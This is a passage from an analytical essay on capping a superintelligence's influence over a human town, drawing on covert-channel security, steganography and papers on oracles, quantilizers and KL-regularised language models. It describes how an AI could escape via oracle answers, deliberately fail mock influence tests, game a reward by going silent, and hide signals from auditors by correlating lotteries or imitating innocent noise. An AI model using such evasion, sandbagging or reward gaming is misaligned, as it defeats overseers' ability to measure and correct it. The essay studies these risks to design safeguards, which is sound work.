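Most of that force comes from removing the last few messages that remain as the cap tightens. Aybas and Turkel (2019) prove in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* that adding a message to $k$ existing ones can raise the sender's payoff by at most $2/(k-1)$ of its current value. A third message could at most triple the payoff, and a twenty-second could add no more than 10%. A compact that cut the superintelligence's vocabulary from 1,000 messages to 900 would achieve very little. If the town faces a single yes/no decision, even a cut to two messages would not lower the superintelligence's payoff.

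### Oracles with a short list of answers

Researchers had already proposed limits in bits for an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a low-bandwidth oracle that has to choose its answer from a list. Its operators leave out any answer that might lead to its escape. In the most extreme version, the only answers are yes and no. To allow more general answers, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

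Armstrong and O'Rourke claimed that an oracle with this design would be useful and would not manipulate its users into releasing it, even if it were arbitrarily intelligent and wanted to get out. One condition is that the oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it might build up a dangerous message from answers that are each harmless. Several oracles could also build such a message together. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, but if they can't check the first half before they see the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

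The claim also covers only escape, not harm in general. A yes-or-no answer could still decide the water tariff. Much of the safety comes from the vetted list and from the oracle's indifference to the future, which makes it less strategic. But a superintelligence that had signed a long-term compact would presumably care a great deal about the future. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle gives little guarantee of safety.

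Armstrong and O'Rourke saw a further danger in answers that come true because people hear them. If an oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy it and push up the price. They thought the worst questions were those where the oracle could make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. A cap can address this by limiting how much more likely any outcome may become.

### A cap on how much more likely an event can become

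Let $Q(\omega)$ be the probability of outcome $\omega$ under the baseline and $P(\omega)$ its probability with the influence. A ratio cap of $k$ bits requires, for every outcome,

$$P(\omega) \le 2^k \, Q(\omega).$$

With $k = 1$, nothing may become more than twice as likely. Now let $h(\omega)$ be the harm in each outcome, measured in any way that never goes below zero. The expected harm is the sum of the harms weighted by their probabilities, so

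$$E_P[h] = \sum_\omega P(\omega)\,h(\omega) \le 2^k \sum_\omega Q(\omega)\,h(\omega) = 2^k \, E_Q[h].$$

Suppose that under the baseline the town has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a flood that would kill 10 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill 500. The expected number of deaths is $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$ a year. Under a one-bit ratio cap, the superintelligence can't raise that number above 1.2.

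A strategic sender gains nothing by concentrating its influence on one disaster, because no disaster can become more than twice as likely. The parties don't need to agree beforehand on what counts as harm, since the inequality holds for every measure $h$. No looser rule would give the same guarantee. If some outcome could become three times as likely, expected harm could triple for someone who cared only about that outcome.

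The guarantee covers only expected harm, so a disaster that was possible under the baseline can still happen. It also counts harm separately from benefit, so a superintelligence could not use the lives its medicines save to justify a higher risk of floods.

The same inequality underlies an earlier proposal for AI systems called quantilizers. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a paper for a 2016 workshop as a safer alternative to AI that always takes the highest-scoring action, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is 10%, each action in that group becomes ten times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen.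 The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the baseline, or a hundred times if $q$ is 1%. These limits are ratio caps of 3.3 and 6.6 bits. Taylor also showed that no other strategy serves the goal better while keeping to the same bound on harm.

Quantilizers suggest a way around the need for a model of how people respond. If no act $a$ is more than $2^k$ times as likely as under the baseline, the same is true of every consequence:

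$$P(\omega) = \sum_a P(a)\,p(\omega \mid a) \le 2^k \sum_a Q(a)\,p(\omega \mid a) = 2^k \, Q(\omega).$$

The parties can therefore cap the acts, which they can list, without knowing how people will respond to them, $p(\omega \mid a)$. Suppose the published default is to draw each month's delivery day at random from eight days. If the superintelligence may strike out any four days before the draw, each remaining day's chance rises from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4. No result of the delivery can then become more than twice as likely, however well the superintelligence understands the voters. If it could pick the day itself, a result could become up to eight times as likely.

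This works only if people respond to the delivery day and not to how the superintelligence chose it. The factors also multiply, so striking out half the days every month for a year allows a total factor of $2^{12}$, or 4,096. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, so a ratio cap, like a limit on capacity, would have to apply to the total.

### Why an average is not enough

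A similar-looking rule gives much weaker protection. Relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, measures the average number of bits by which outcomes have become more likely than under the baseline:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_\omega P(\omega) \log_2 \frac{P(\omega)}{Q(\omega)}.$$

A ratio cap limits every term $\log_2 (P/Q)$, whereas a budget of relative entropy limits only their average. A strategic sender can leave most outcomes almost unchanged and use the whole budget on one rare event. With a budget of one bit, the sender can raise an event's probability from $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, to about 7%, roughly 70,000 times the baseline. Its log ratio is then 16 bits, but the event happens only 7% of the time, so it adds just 1.1 bits to the average. The other outcomes become slightly less likely, which brings the average down to one bit.

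| Baseline probability | Highest under a one-bit ratio cap | Highest under a one-bit relative entropy budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 7% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | 3% |

If a disaster is a million times rarer at baseline, the highest probability the sender can give it under the relative entropy budget falls only by about half. Shannon capacity has the same weakness because mutual information is an average of relative entropies. A cap on displacement is no better, since a limit of 0.07 would also let the sender raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 7%.

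AI developers have used relative entropy to keep language models close to familiar behaviour during training. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested how well this works. They trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Over a whole conversation, the model could depart from its original behaviour by at most 20 nats of relative entropy, or about 29 bits.

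The model learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made mutual silence a dependable way to score. Silence was improbable at first, so switching to it used much of the model's budget. Staying silent used very little, because once a conversation has gone quiet, the original model also predicts more silence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, although the budget per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total rather than the rate per word. The same advice would apply to a compact, since using a large share of the budget at the start may be enough to change everything that follows.

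They also examined total variation distance, the measure behind displacement, and found it worse. They prove that under a limit of that type, the only acts that become more likely are those that best serve the AI's goal, even if the baseline is perfectly trustworthy. People want a limit because the goal may be wrong, and if it is, those are the acts they have most reason to fear.

### What the ratio cap costs

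How well a ratio cap limits harm depends on its baseline. If the parties put the chance of some disaster at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in a million, a one-bit cap would let the superintelligence raise it to 2 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times the true figure. The probabilities of rare events are also the hardest to check against experience. An advantage of using a published lottery over acts as the town's baseline is that everyone knows its probabilities exactly. But the lottery must be safe, because the cap only limits harm to a multiple of what the lottery would cause.

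Learning the baseline from people's behaviour would be risky. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal learner gives too much probability to things the people it imitates would never do. In an unfamiliar situation it has too little evidence to rule those acts out, and simple ones are especially hard for it to rule out. This may have happened with the silent teacher. In a version with half the budget, the model could make a conversation at most about 22,000 times as likely, on a logarithmic average, as the original model, which imitates people, would. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The model probably stayed within its limit when measured against the imitation but exceeded it when measured against real people.

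Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious baseline, which gives each act the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. The AI asks for help if this baseline leaves it no permitted act. The parties to a compact could likewise use the lowest credible estimate of each harmful event's probability. This would make the cap stricter wherever the parties were unsure, and the superintelligence would have to stop and ask more often. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute their baseline, and they expect any such limit to hold back superhuman performance.

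The cap also blocks rare good outcomes. If the town's doctors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of curing a disease this year, a one-bit cap would let the superintelligence raise that chance to at most 2 in 1,000. MIRI makes the same point about quantilizers, which are less likely to find extraordinary strategies, good or bad. Taylor proposed requiring low impact only in a restricted area, and a compact could similarly apply the cap only to the human domain. A cure would still change events in the human domain, so the parties would have to exempt it. The bound on expected harm still holds as long as the exempt outcomes are harmless. But the superintelligence might then look for outcomes that qualify as a cure and cause some other harm, such as a treatment that makes every patient dependent on it for life.

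But the cap is too loose for events that are already likely. A one-bit cap lets the superintelligence make any event with a baseline probability of 50% certain, so it could decide every evenly balanced vote in the town without breaching the cap. To stop it from raising the probability of either outcome of such a vote above 60%, the parties would have to lower the cap to $\log_2 1.2$, or 0.26 bits. If they applied that cap to everything, the superintelligence could raise the doctors' chance of a cure only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000.

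## How low would the limit have to be?

No single limit would work, because any limit low enough to protect the gravest decisions would also stop most useful dealings with a superintelligence. The Orange Book's limits had a similar weakness, since no specific policy justified them. In his 1993 manual, the *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, Gligor recommended a threat analysis instead. The people responsible for a particular system would work out what a spy could take from it, how long the information would stay valuable, and how likely they would be to notice the leak.

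### Satellite images and encryption keys

Gligor gives the example of a system that processes classified satellite images of crops. It handles up to 10,000 images of about 2.1 million bits each, and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that the Department of Defense called "high". An image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so a spy could get at most 18 in an hour, less than 0.2% of the archive. Copying the whole archive would take more than three weeks, and auditors would very probably notice a channel in use for that long. Gligor therefore considered a limit of 10,000 bits per second, or even higher, acceptable for this system.

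He contrasts this with a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which stays in use for a login session of 8 hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in 640 seconds, or just under 11 minutes, and the spy can use it for the remaining 98% of the session. Auditors have much less chance of noticing such a short leak. To make the leak last the whole session, the channel must be no faster than

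$$\frac{64}{8 \times 3600} \approx 0.0022 \text{ bits per second},$$

and Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002. That is five million times lower than his limit for the images.

Both limits are too lenient if the sender is strategic. The limit for images assumes that they are all worth about the same, but a spy who wants a picture of one particular field needs only 200 seconds. Gligor noticed a related problem, which is that information about where the images came from might be more secret than the images, so trusted software might have to process it separately. The limit for keys assumes that the spy needs every bit. But at 0.002 bits per second, about 29 bits leak in the first four hours, leaving some 40 billion possible keys, which a modern computer could try in minutes.

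Gligor also considered who could receive a leak and how hard the channel was to use. If a system holds only Secret and Top Secret data and nothing can leak below Secret, he thought even 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second might be acceptable. He saw processor-scheduling channels as less of a threat than their speed suggests, because a spy has little control over the schedule and other programs add noise. A compact should give much less weight to difficulty, since a superintelligence may easily use channels that are hard for a human spy to use.

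Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, doubted that a low rate was usually a good reason to tolerate a leak. A channel so noisy that it delivers only a millionth of a bit per second still leaks the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days, so in their view the noise only delays the compromise. They accepted slow leaks where secrets expire before they can get out, or where an organisation can put a price on its secrets and show that stealing them would be unprofitable, though they thought it foolish to price national security secrets.

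Many political decisions have a deadline, such as a vote, after which influence is worth little. But a decision needs so few bits that even a very slow channel may deliver them in time.

### The same rates applied to human decisions

A channel of 0.1 bits per second can carry about 3.2 million bits a year. That is only one and a half images from a satellite database, but it is a very large amount of information in human affairs.

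| What the bits would select | Bits needed | Time at 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One side of a yes/no decision | 1 | 10 seconds |
| One of 200 countries | 8 | 80 seconds |
| The order of ten items on a council's agenda | 22 | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| One person among 8 billion | 33 | 5 minutes 30 seconds |
| A building code with 2,000 yes/no clauses | 2,000 | 5 hours 33 minutes |

Thirty-three bits are enough to single out anyone alive because $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion. If the superintelligence had an accomplice willing to bribe or threaten people, this channel could give the accomplice more than 95,000 names a year.

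Suppose the parties set a universal limit low enough to protect the town's vote on the water tariff. If the town debates the tariff for 30 days, the limit has to be less than 1 bit per 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. This is about 260,000 times slower than 0.1 bits per second, and would allow the superintelligence only 12 bits a year for all its dealings with the town. If it sells 500 goods and once a year picks the price of each from 32 possible levels, the prices alone take 2,500 bits a year. A universal limit of 2,500 bits a year would allow the price list, but the superintelligence could then use the same bits on 2,500 yes/no decisions instead.

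### A schedule graded by stakes

The parties could instead grade decisions by how much harm a bad outcome would do and how hard it would be to reverse, and set a limit for each grade. Since important decisions are rare, a limit per decision makes more sense than a limit per second. The townspeople could start by deciding, without any information theory, how often they would let the superintelligence get the result it wants when a yes/no decision is evenly balanced. If they choose a proportion $p$, the corresponding capacity is $1 - H(p)$.

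| Decision | Highest chance of the result the superintelligence wants | Shannon capacity (bits per decision) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the town's buses | 100% | 1 |
| Opening hours of the library | 75% | 0.19 |
| Water tariff | 60% | 0.029 |
| Sale of the town's water rights | 51% | 0.0003 |

These limits apply to the result of the decision, because the superintelligence can control the result almost entirely even under a limit on each voter. They also assume that it can shift the chance equally towards yes or no. If it could only shift the chance towards yes, 0.029 bits would let it raise the chance of a yes to nearly 70%, so the schedule should state the permitted chance as well as the number of bits. For rare disasters, the parties would still need a ratio cap.

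Grading the decisions would be difficult because a strategic sender would look for minor decisions with major consequences, such as appointing the clerk who counts the votes on the water rights. The town could grade each decision by the most serious matter it might plausibly affect, but that would put many routine appointments in the strictest grade, and people would still miss some connections that the superintelligence could see.

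The NIST control on covert channels, as CSF Tools reproduces it, includes an optional step of testing some channels to find which ones a spy could exploit. The town could similarly ask the superintelligence to try to sway mock decisions. If it succeeded, the townspeople would learn that they needed a tighter limit, but they would learn much less if it failed, because a superintelligence that wanted loose limits could fail on purpose.

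### Why the channels have to be measured together

Even a well-graded schedule could fail if the parties measured each route separately, as developers did under the Orange Book, because adding up the separate rates can give too low a total. Two programs that communicate covertly spend part of their time coordinating, and if they use several channels as a group, they can spread that time across them. As a rough correction, Gligor sets the time for switching between programs to zero before adding the rates. In the inode channel described earlier, switching takes 6 of the 21.15 milliseconds needed for each bit, so the correction raises the rate from 47 to 66 bits per second. A superintelligence could similarly save effort by working out once which voters are undecided and using that knowledge on every ballot question.

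Adding up the capacities of smaller channels can also miss a leak completely. Browne (1994), in *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis*, describes a toy system with two secret inputs and three public outputs, each of them a one or a zero. Any one or two of the outputs behave like fair coin tosses whatever the inputs are, so each of those smaller channels has zero capacity. But the chance that the three outputs contain an odd number of ones ranges from 28% to 88%, depending on the inputs. Browne's probabilities imply that the three outputs together have a capacity of about 0.29 bits per clock tick.

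Browne proved that such systems exist for any number of inputs and outputs. The case of two outputs is the easiest to follow. Suppose the compact tries to prevent signalling by requiring a lottery to decide whether each month's medicines arrive in the morning or the afternoon, and another to decide whether the invoice is on white or blue paper. The superintelligence runs both lotteries and secretly uses one coin for both. It can choose between two arrangements:

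| Arrangement | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | Morning, white | Afternoon, blue |
| B | Morning, blue | Afternoon, white |

Under both arrangements, half the deliveries come in the morning and half the invoices are white, so a councillor who sees only the delivery or only the invoice learns nothing. A councillor who sees both can tell which arrangement the superintelligence has chosen that month, and so receives one bit from two channels that each have zero capacity on their own.

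Browne suspected that such hidden channels generally have little capacity. In his general construction, capacity shrinks as the numbers of inputs and outputs grow. But a system can hide a full bit in any number of binary outputs. It chooses all but one at random, then sets the last to make the number of ones odd or even, depending on which bit the sender wants to send.

A cap on each person has the same gap, and the superintelligence can exploit it without anyone decoding anything. Suppose a new well needs the approval of two inspectors. Each receives two true reports, one favourable and one unfavourable, and follows whichever he reads first. The compact requires a coin toss to decide the order. If the superintelligence tosses a separate coin for each inspector, both approve a quarter of the time. If it uses the same toss for both, they both approve half the time, and if it always gives them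 opposite orders, they never both approve. In all three cases each inspector approves half the wells he considers, so his own behaviour shows no influence, yet the superintelligence can set the well's chance of approval anywhere between 0 and 50%.

Lowering the cap per person or per route would not help, because the influence measured that way is already zero. The parties would have to measure the combined effect of everything the superintelligence does on everyone involved. Counting the superintelligence's options partly avoids this problem. In the invoice example, it chooses between two arrangements each month, so it can send at most one bit a month, provided the town knows it has this choice.

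Browne calls a set of channels "complete" if the channels, together with random noise, account for everything an outsider can see the system do. He wasn't confident that analysts could find a complete set for an arbitrary system, because the search might never end. He suggested designing systems so that all covert flow has to pass through a few known points. The town could do this by requiring the superintelligence to do all its business through one office, limiting it to a short list of permitted acts, and having the townspeople run the lotteries. These rules would not cover the superintelligence's effects on wages or the river, which would need separate limits.

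### What a lower limit costs

The noise and delays that reduce a channel's capacity also affect honest users. Moskowitz and Kang calculate this effect for a database in which every user has to agree before anyone can change a record. A trusted program collects the votes and reveals only whether the change went through. A spy with access to secrets can signal a one by vetoing a change and a zero by agreeing to it. Other users sometimes veto changes too, so a zero may arrive as a one.

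The system could therefore make the channel noisier by increasing the number of vetoes. If there are 15 users and each vetoes with probability $p$, a change goes through with probability $(1-p)^{15}$, and when no spy is present the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^{15}}.$$

Moskowitz and Kang count each attempt as one clock tick. The table adds the capacity of the spy's channel, calculated from the same model.

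| Chance that each user vetoes | Capacity (bits per attempt) | Average attempts per change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 28 |
| 0.35 | 0.002 | 640 |

Over this range, halving the capacity roughly doubles the wait. If each attempt takes one second, a veto probability of 0.35 lowers the channel's capacity to 0.002 bits per second, Gligor's limit for encryption keys. An ordinary change then takes more than ten minutes on average.

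Better engineering can sometimes avoid much of this loss of performance. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers a program at a low level of secrecy that sends data to one at a high level. The low program needs an acknowledgement of each message to determine whether to send it again. But malicious code in the high program can signal to the low one by varying how long the acknowledgements take. Slowing all acknowledgements to meet the Orange Book's limits would also slow the legitimate traffic.

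Kang and Moskowitz's solution, the "pump", is a trusted device that sits between the two programs and can store messages. It acknowledges each message itself after a random delay, and the high program collects the messages at its own pace. The pump adjusts its average delay to match the high program's recent response times. When there is no spy, messages enter about as fast as they leave, so the pump barely slows communication. A spy who slows the high program to signal raises that average, which delays later acknowledgements and slows the spy's own channel. Kang and Moskowitz chose random delays with no upper limit because a spy could send an unmistakable signal by exceeding a known maximum.

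They estimate that a pump with room for $n$ messages reduces the worst-case capacity to $1/n$ of its value without the pump. If acknowledgements could otherwise leak up to 100 bits per second, room for 100 messages would reduce this to 1 bit per second. The estimate is based on three strategies that a spy might use, and a superintelligence might think of another. For one of the three, in which the spy signals only by shifting the average delay, a full analysis was too complicated, so they relied partly on judgment.

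The town could build something like a pump by keeping three months' supply of medicines in its own warehouse. The pharmacy would draw on the warehouse, so patients would still get their medicines on time if a delivery came two days late. To cause a shortage just before the tariff vote, the superintelligence would have to hold back deliveries for three months, giving the town time to find out why. The town would have to pay for storage and expired medicines. Like the pump, the warehouse only hides timing, so it would do nothing about influence through advice, where people want the content to get through.

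### Trade, warning and help

A very low limit would do the most harm to advice and warnings. A flood warning of 50 characters takes 400 bits, so sending it would take more than an hour at 0.1 bits per second and more than two days at 0.002. The parties could shorten the message by agreeing in advance on a list of 256 possible warnings, since 8 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At 0.1 bits per second, a warning would then arrive in 80 seconds.

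A ratio cap limits rare good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it would still make a warning to evacuate almost useless. The parties would have to exempt warnings, and the superintelligence could then use a false alarm on election day to keep people away from the polls. They could reduce this risk by letting the superintelligence warn only the town's own flood office, which would check the river before telling anyone else. But if a flood came quickly, the time taken to check could make the warning too late.

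Adding noise works no better for medical advice. If a patient is equally likely to have an illness or not, a reliable diagnosis takes one bit. Under the water tariff's limit of 0.029 bits, the diagnosis would be right only 60% of the time. People would want to exempt medical advice from the schedule, which is reasonable for most patients but less so for a mayor whose diagnosis could affect whether she stands for re-election.

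A limit of 12 bits a year would make the town's trade less flexible, because the superintelligence could reset only two of its 500 prices. The rest would stay fixed when a bad harvest or a new discovery changed what the goods were worth, so some goods would run short and others would go unsold. The parties could use a formula that adjusts prices to public figures, such as the size of the harvest. This would take no bits as long as the superintelligence couldn't influence the figures.

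Full separation would avoid these leaks, but with greater drawbacks. Proctor and Neumann describe a computer system with separate, unconnected hardware for each level of secrecy. It has no covert channels, but people have to carry data between the machines or retype it, which makes the work slower and less accurate. They warn that attempts to get around these limitations can produce procedures so complicated that accidental leaks become frequent and deliberate ones easy to arrange. They prefer a redesign in which each processor handles only one level and the levels share simpler devices, such as disk drives. They expect this to be somewhat less efficient but still practical.

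The same could happen in the town. If people can't get a diagnosis or a flood forecast at home, some will cross the river and ask the superintelligence in private. Those conversations would be outside the schedule, and nobody would count the bits. A limit that cuts people off from help they badly want may therefore increase the influence it was supposed to reduce. The parties should look for designs like the warehouse and the list of warnings before they tighten a limit.

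## Could use of the tolerated channel be audited?

An auditor could check fairly easily whether the superintelligence had followed a clear published rule, but would find it much harder to tell from events in the town whether the superintelligence was steering people through the choices the rule left to it. Computer security had the same difficulty with the channels that the Orange Book left open to audit.

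### Audit as a deterrent

Gligor describes auditing as a deterrent, since users remain free to exploit a known channel but can expect the system to detect it. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) adds that this works only if would-be offenders know that the audit exists and that somebody is actively using it to look for them. If deterrence fails, the records still help an organisation assess the damage.

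A superintelligence could probably estimate its chance of getting caught well, unlike a human spy, who can only guess. It could then use the channel only when the gain was worth the risk. The town could make the estimate harder by drawing lots each month to decide which deliveries and letters to examine closely. The superintelligence would know about the audit but not which items it would cover. A deterrent also needs a penalty, which the compact would have to set.

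Deterrence can also push a spy towards the channels that are hardest to audit. The Unix directory channel has no noise, which makes it convenient for a spy but also easier to audit correctly. Gligor thought spies might avoid it for that reason and use a noisier channel, such as the one based on process numbers.

### What the auditors had to establish

Gligor held that to deter anyone, an audit had to detect each use of a channel, or at least of a type of channel, and identify both the sender and the receiver. It should be impossible to evade, and it should raise no false alarms, because these could make covert use impossible to distinguish from harmless activity. An auditor who met these requirements could then estimate how fast information had actually leaked and check whether a sender had kept within a cap.

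Gligor conceded that most of the obstacles to auditing were fundamental and affected most operating systems. Auditors generally can't recover the content of a leak, because the sender can encrypt it first. They also can't tell a message from noise, unless the record shows an unbroken run of zeros or ones. An auditor enforcing a simple cap in bits might not need the content. But if the cap varied with the stakes of each decision, the auditor would have to know which decision each bit was meant to influence.

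Innocent and covert use can also look the same. In the inode channel described earlier, the sender fills a table of open files and the receiver tries to open one more. An ordinary audit record gives the program, the type of request, the file and whether the request succeeded. If the record shows that a program opened a file successfully, the program may have been a sender taking the last place in the table, a receiver reading a zero, or a word processor opening a letter. A failed request is more informative, but in Unix the same error can mean that either of two tables is full.

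The *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* recommends recording the shared variable itself, such as the state of a table, but the audit formats of the time had no field for it. Even with that record, one request may affect several variables at once, and a user can exploit this to make a signal on one channel look like noise on several.

Some timing channels cannot practically be audited. On a machine with several processors, each instruction that uses memory briefly occupies a shared path, and a program on another processor can detect the resulting delay. A complete log would have to cover almost everything the machine did.

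The National Computer Security Center's guide stated that systems must audit storage channels with bandwidths above 10 bits per second. But six years later, Gligor read the criteria as requiring only the ability to audit, and observed that this made audit less of a deterrent.

The town's auditor would face the same ambiguity. A ledger might show that the medicines came two days late in the week before the tariff vote. The entry would be the same whether the superintelligence delayed them on purpose or a storm closed the bridge.

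### The square-root law

Much of the mathematical theory of how much a sender can hide among innocent events comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in things that look innocent, such as photographs. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, sums up the main result, the square-root law, under which the amount of information someone can hide safely grows only with the square root of the space available for hiding it.

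Suppose the auditor knows that storms and breakdowns make exactly 10% of deliveries late. Out of 100 deliveries, about 10 will be late, though the number will typically vary by about 3 by chance. If the superintelligence delays 3 more on purpose, a total of 13 will not look unusual. An auditor who raised the alarm at 12 or more late deliveries would accuse an innocent superintelligence roughly three times in ten, and miss a guilty one about as often.

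Out of 10,000 deliveries, about 1,000 will be late, with a typical variation of 30. The superintelligence can therefore hide 30 deliberate delays as well as it could hide 3 among 100 deliveries. With a hundred times as many deliveries, it can hide only ten times as many delays, so the share of deliveries it can misuse falls from 3% to 0.3%.

Ker proves the simplest version of the law in the same way. A picture has $n$ independent black or white pixels, and the sender uses $m$ of them. The auditor counts the white pixels. The hidden message shifts the count by an amount proportional to $m$, while chance shifts it by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, an auditor with a large enough picture can detect the message with any desired reliability. If $m$ grows more slowly, every test becomes almost useless as the picture gets larger.

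Real pictures are less simple because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the law to pictures in which each pixel depends on the one before. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich, 2008) reports tests of three real hiding methods, in which the detectors of the time performed much as the law predicts.

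Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a similar law for noisy channels such as radio links. Alice sends Bob a weak signal, and a warden called Willie listens and tries to decide whether he is hearing anything besides noise. Let $P$ be the average power of Alice's signal and $\sigma^2$ the power of the noise that Willie hears. For a weak signal, the relative entropy between noise alone and noise with the signal is about $P^2/4\sigma^4$ nats per use of the channel. Over $n$ uses these amounts add up, and a standard inequality turns the total into a limit on how well Willie can do:

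$$1 - (\alpha + \beta) \le \frac{P}{2\sigma^2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that Willie raises a false alarm when Alice is silent, and $\beta$ is the probability that he misses her when she is sending. Blind guessing gives $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the left side measures how much better Willie can do than guessing. To keep it small as $n$ grows, Alice must reduce her power in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A weak signal carries information in proportion to its power, so $n$ uses of the channel carry on the order of $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$ bits. If she tries to send more than that, then over a long enough period either Willie is practically certain to detect her or Bob can't decode the message reliably.

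If Bob hears as much noise as Willie and Alice keeps the left side at or below 0.1, the formulas imply that she can hide roughly $0.2\sqrt{n}$ bits.

| Uses of the channel | Hidden bits | Bits per use |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 200 | 0.0002 |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 0.00002 |

The hidden channel has a Shannon capacity of zero because its rate falls towards zero. It can still carry a significant amount of information, as Bash and colleagues point out, and so can the slowing channel that Moskowitz and Kang described.

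The parties to a compact would also need to know the multiplier in front of the square root. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) notes that the basic law leaves it out. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) derives exact multipliers for radio-type channels and for many channels with a fixed set of symbols, but nobody has derived one for a town.

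### When the auditor does not know what is normal

The square-root law depends on what Willie knows and what Alice and Bob keep secret from him. Bash and colleagues assume that Willie knows exactly how the noise behaves and how Alice constructs her code, but not the code itself. Alice and Bob normally have to share the code secretly beforehand. According to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), they don't need to if Bob receives Alice's signal better than Willie does. The superintelligence might not need to share a secret with anyone, because voters can react to a late delivery without decoding it. Its private knowledge of how they will react could serve the same purpose as a shared secret.

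The square-root limit disappears if the sender can imitate innocent behaviour perfectly. Ker explains that nobody can then detect the hidden message, and the amount hidden grows in direct proportion to the number of uses. Wang and Moulin calculated the capacity of such systems in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* and found it to be above zero. For noisy channels, Wang and colleagues state that the dividing line is whether any mixture of the sender's active signals looks exactly like silence. If none does, the square-root limit applies.

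A careless compact could easily allow covert messages that an audit can't detect. Suppose it tells the superintelligence to toss a fair coin each month to choose between a morning and an afternoon delivery. A well-encrypted message also looks like a series of coin tosses, so the superintelligence could send one bit with every delivery, and an auditor who knew exactly how a fair coin behaves would find nothing wrong. This is another reason for the townspeople to run any lottery themselves.

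Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought it unlikely that anyone would ever perfectly imitate something as complex as an innocent digital photograph, because in practice neither the sender nor the warden knows exactly what innocent pictures look like. This is less reassuring if the sender is a superintelligence, which may know what innocent data looks like far better than the auditor does.

A sender can do more without being detected when the auditor is unsure what to expect. Suppose storms and breakdowns really make 9% of deliveries late, but the auditor knows only that the rate is between 9% and 11%. The superintelligence can raise the rate to 11%, and storms and breakdowns could still explain all the late deliveries as far as the auditor knows.

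| Deliveries | Delays that chance variation can hide | Delays that the auditor's uncertainty can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 200 |
| 1 million | 300 | 20,000 |

As deliveries increase, chance variation shrinks relative to the total, but the uncertainty stays at 2% of it, so the amount that can be hidden grows in proportion to $n$ instead of its square root. Researchers have found the same effect in radio. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) studies a case in which interference leaves the warden unsure what he should be hearing, which lets Alice beat the square-root limit.

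Uncertainty does not always have this effect. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker shows that a parallel law holds in one formal model of a detector with imperfect knowledge. But *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such laws "with a pinch of salt", because some models allow hidden messages to grow in proportion to $n$, and researchers disagree about which models are realistic.

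For human society, the pessimistic case seems more likely. An auditor could narrow the range by collecting innocent examples, but once trade has begun, any record of town life may already contain the superintelligence's influence. Older records become less useful as the town changes. Two percentage points would also be remarkable precision for a forecast of a council vote. The auditor knows much more about what innocent behaviour is where the compact specifies it, as it does for a published price.

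### When reading everything is not enough

The auditor could also read every message that the superintelligence sends to the town, but experiments with language models suggest that even a complete reading can miss influence. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to have a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate data made up only of numbers. They then trained a second model, the "student", on the numbers.

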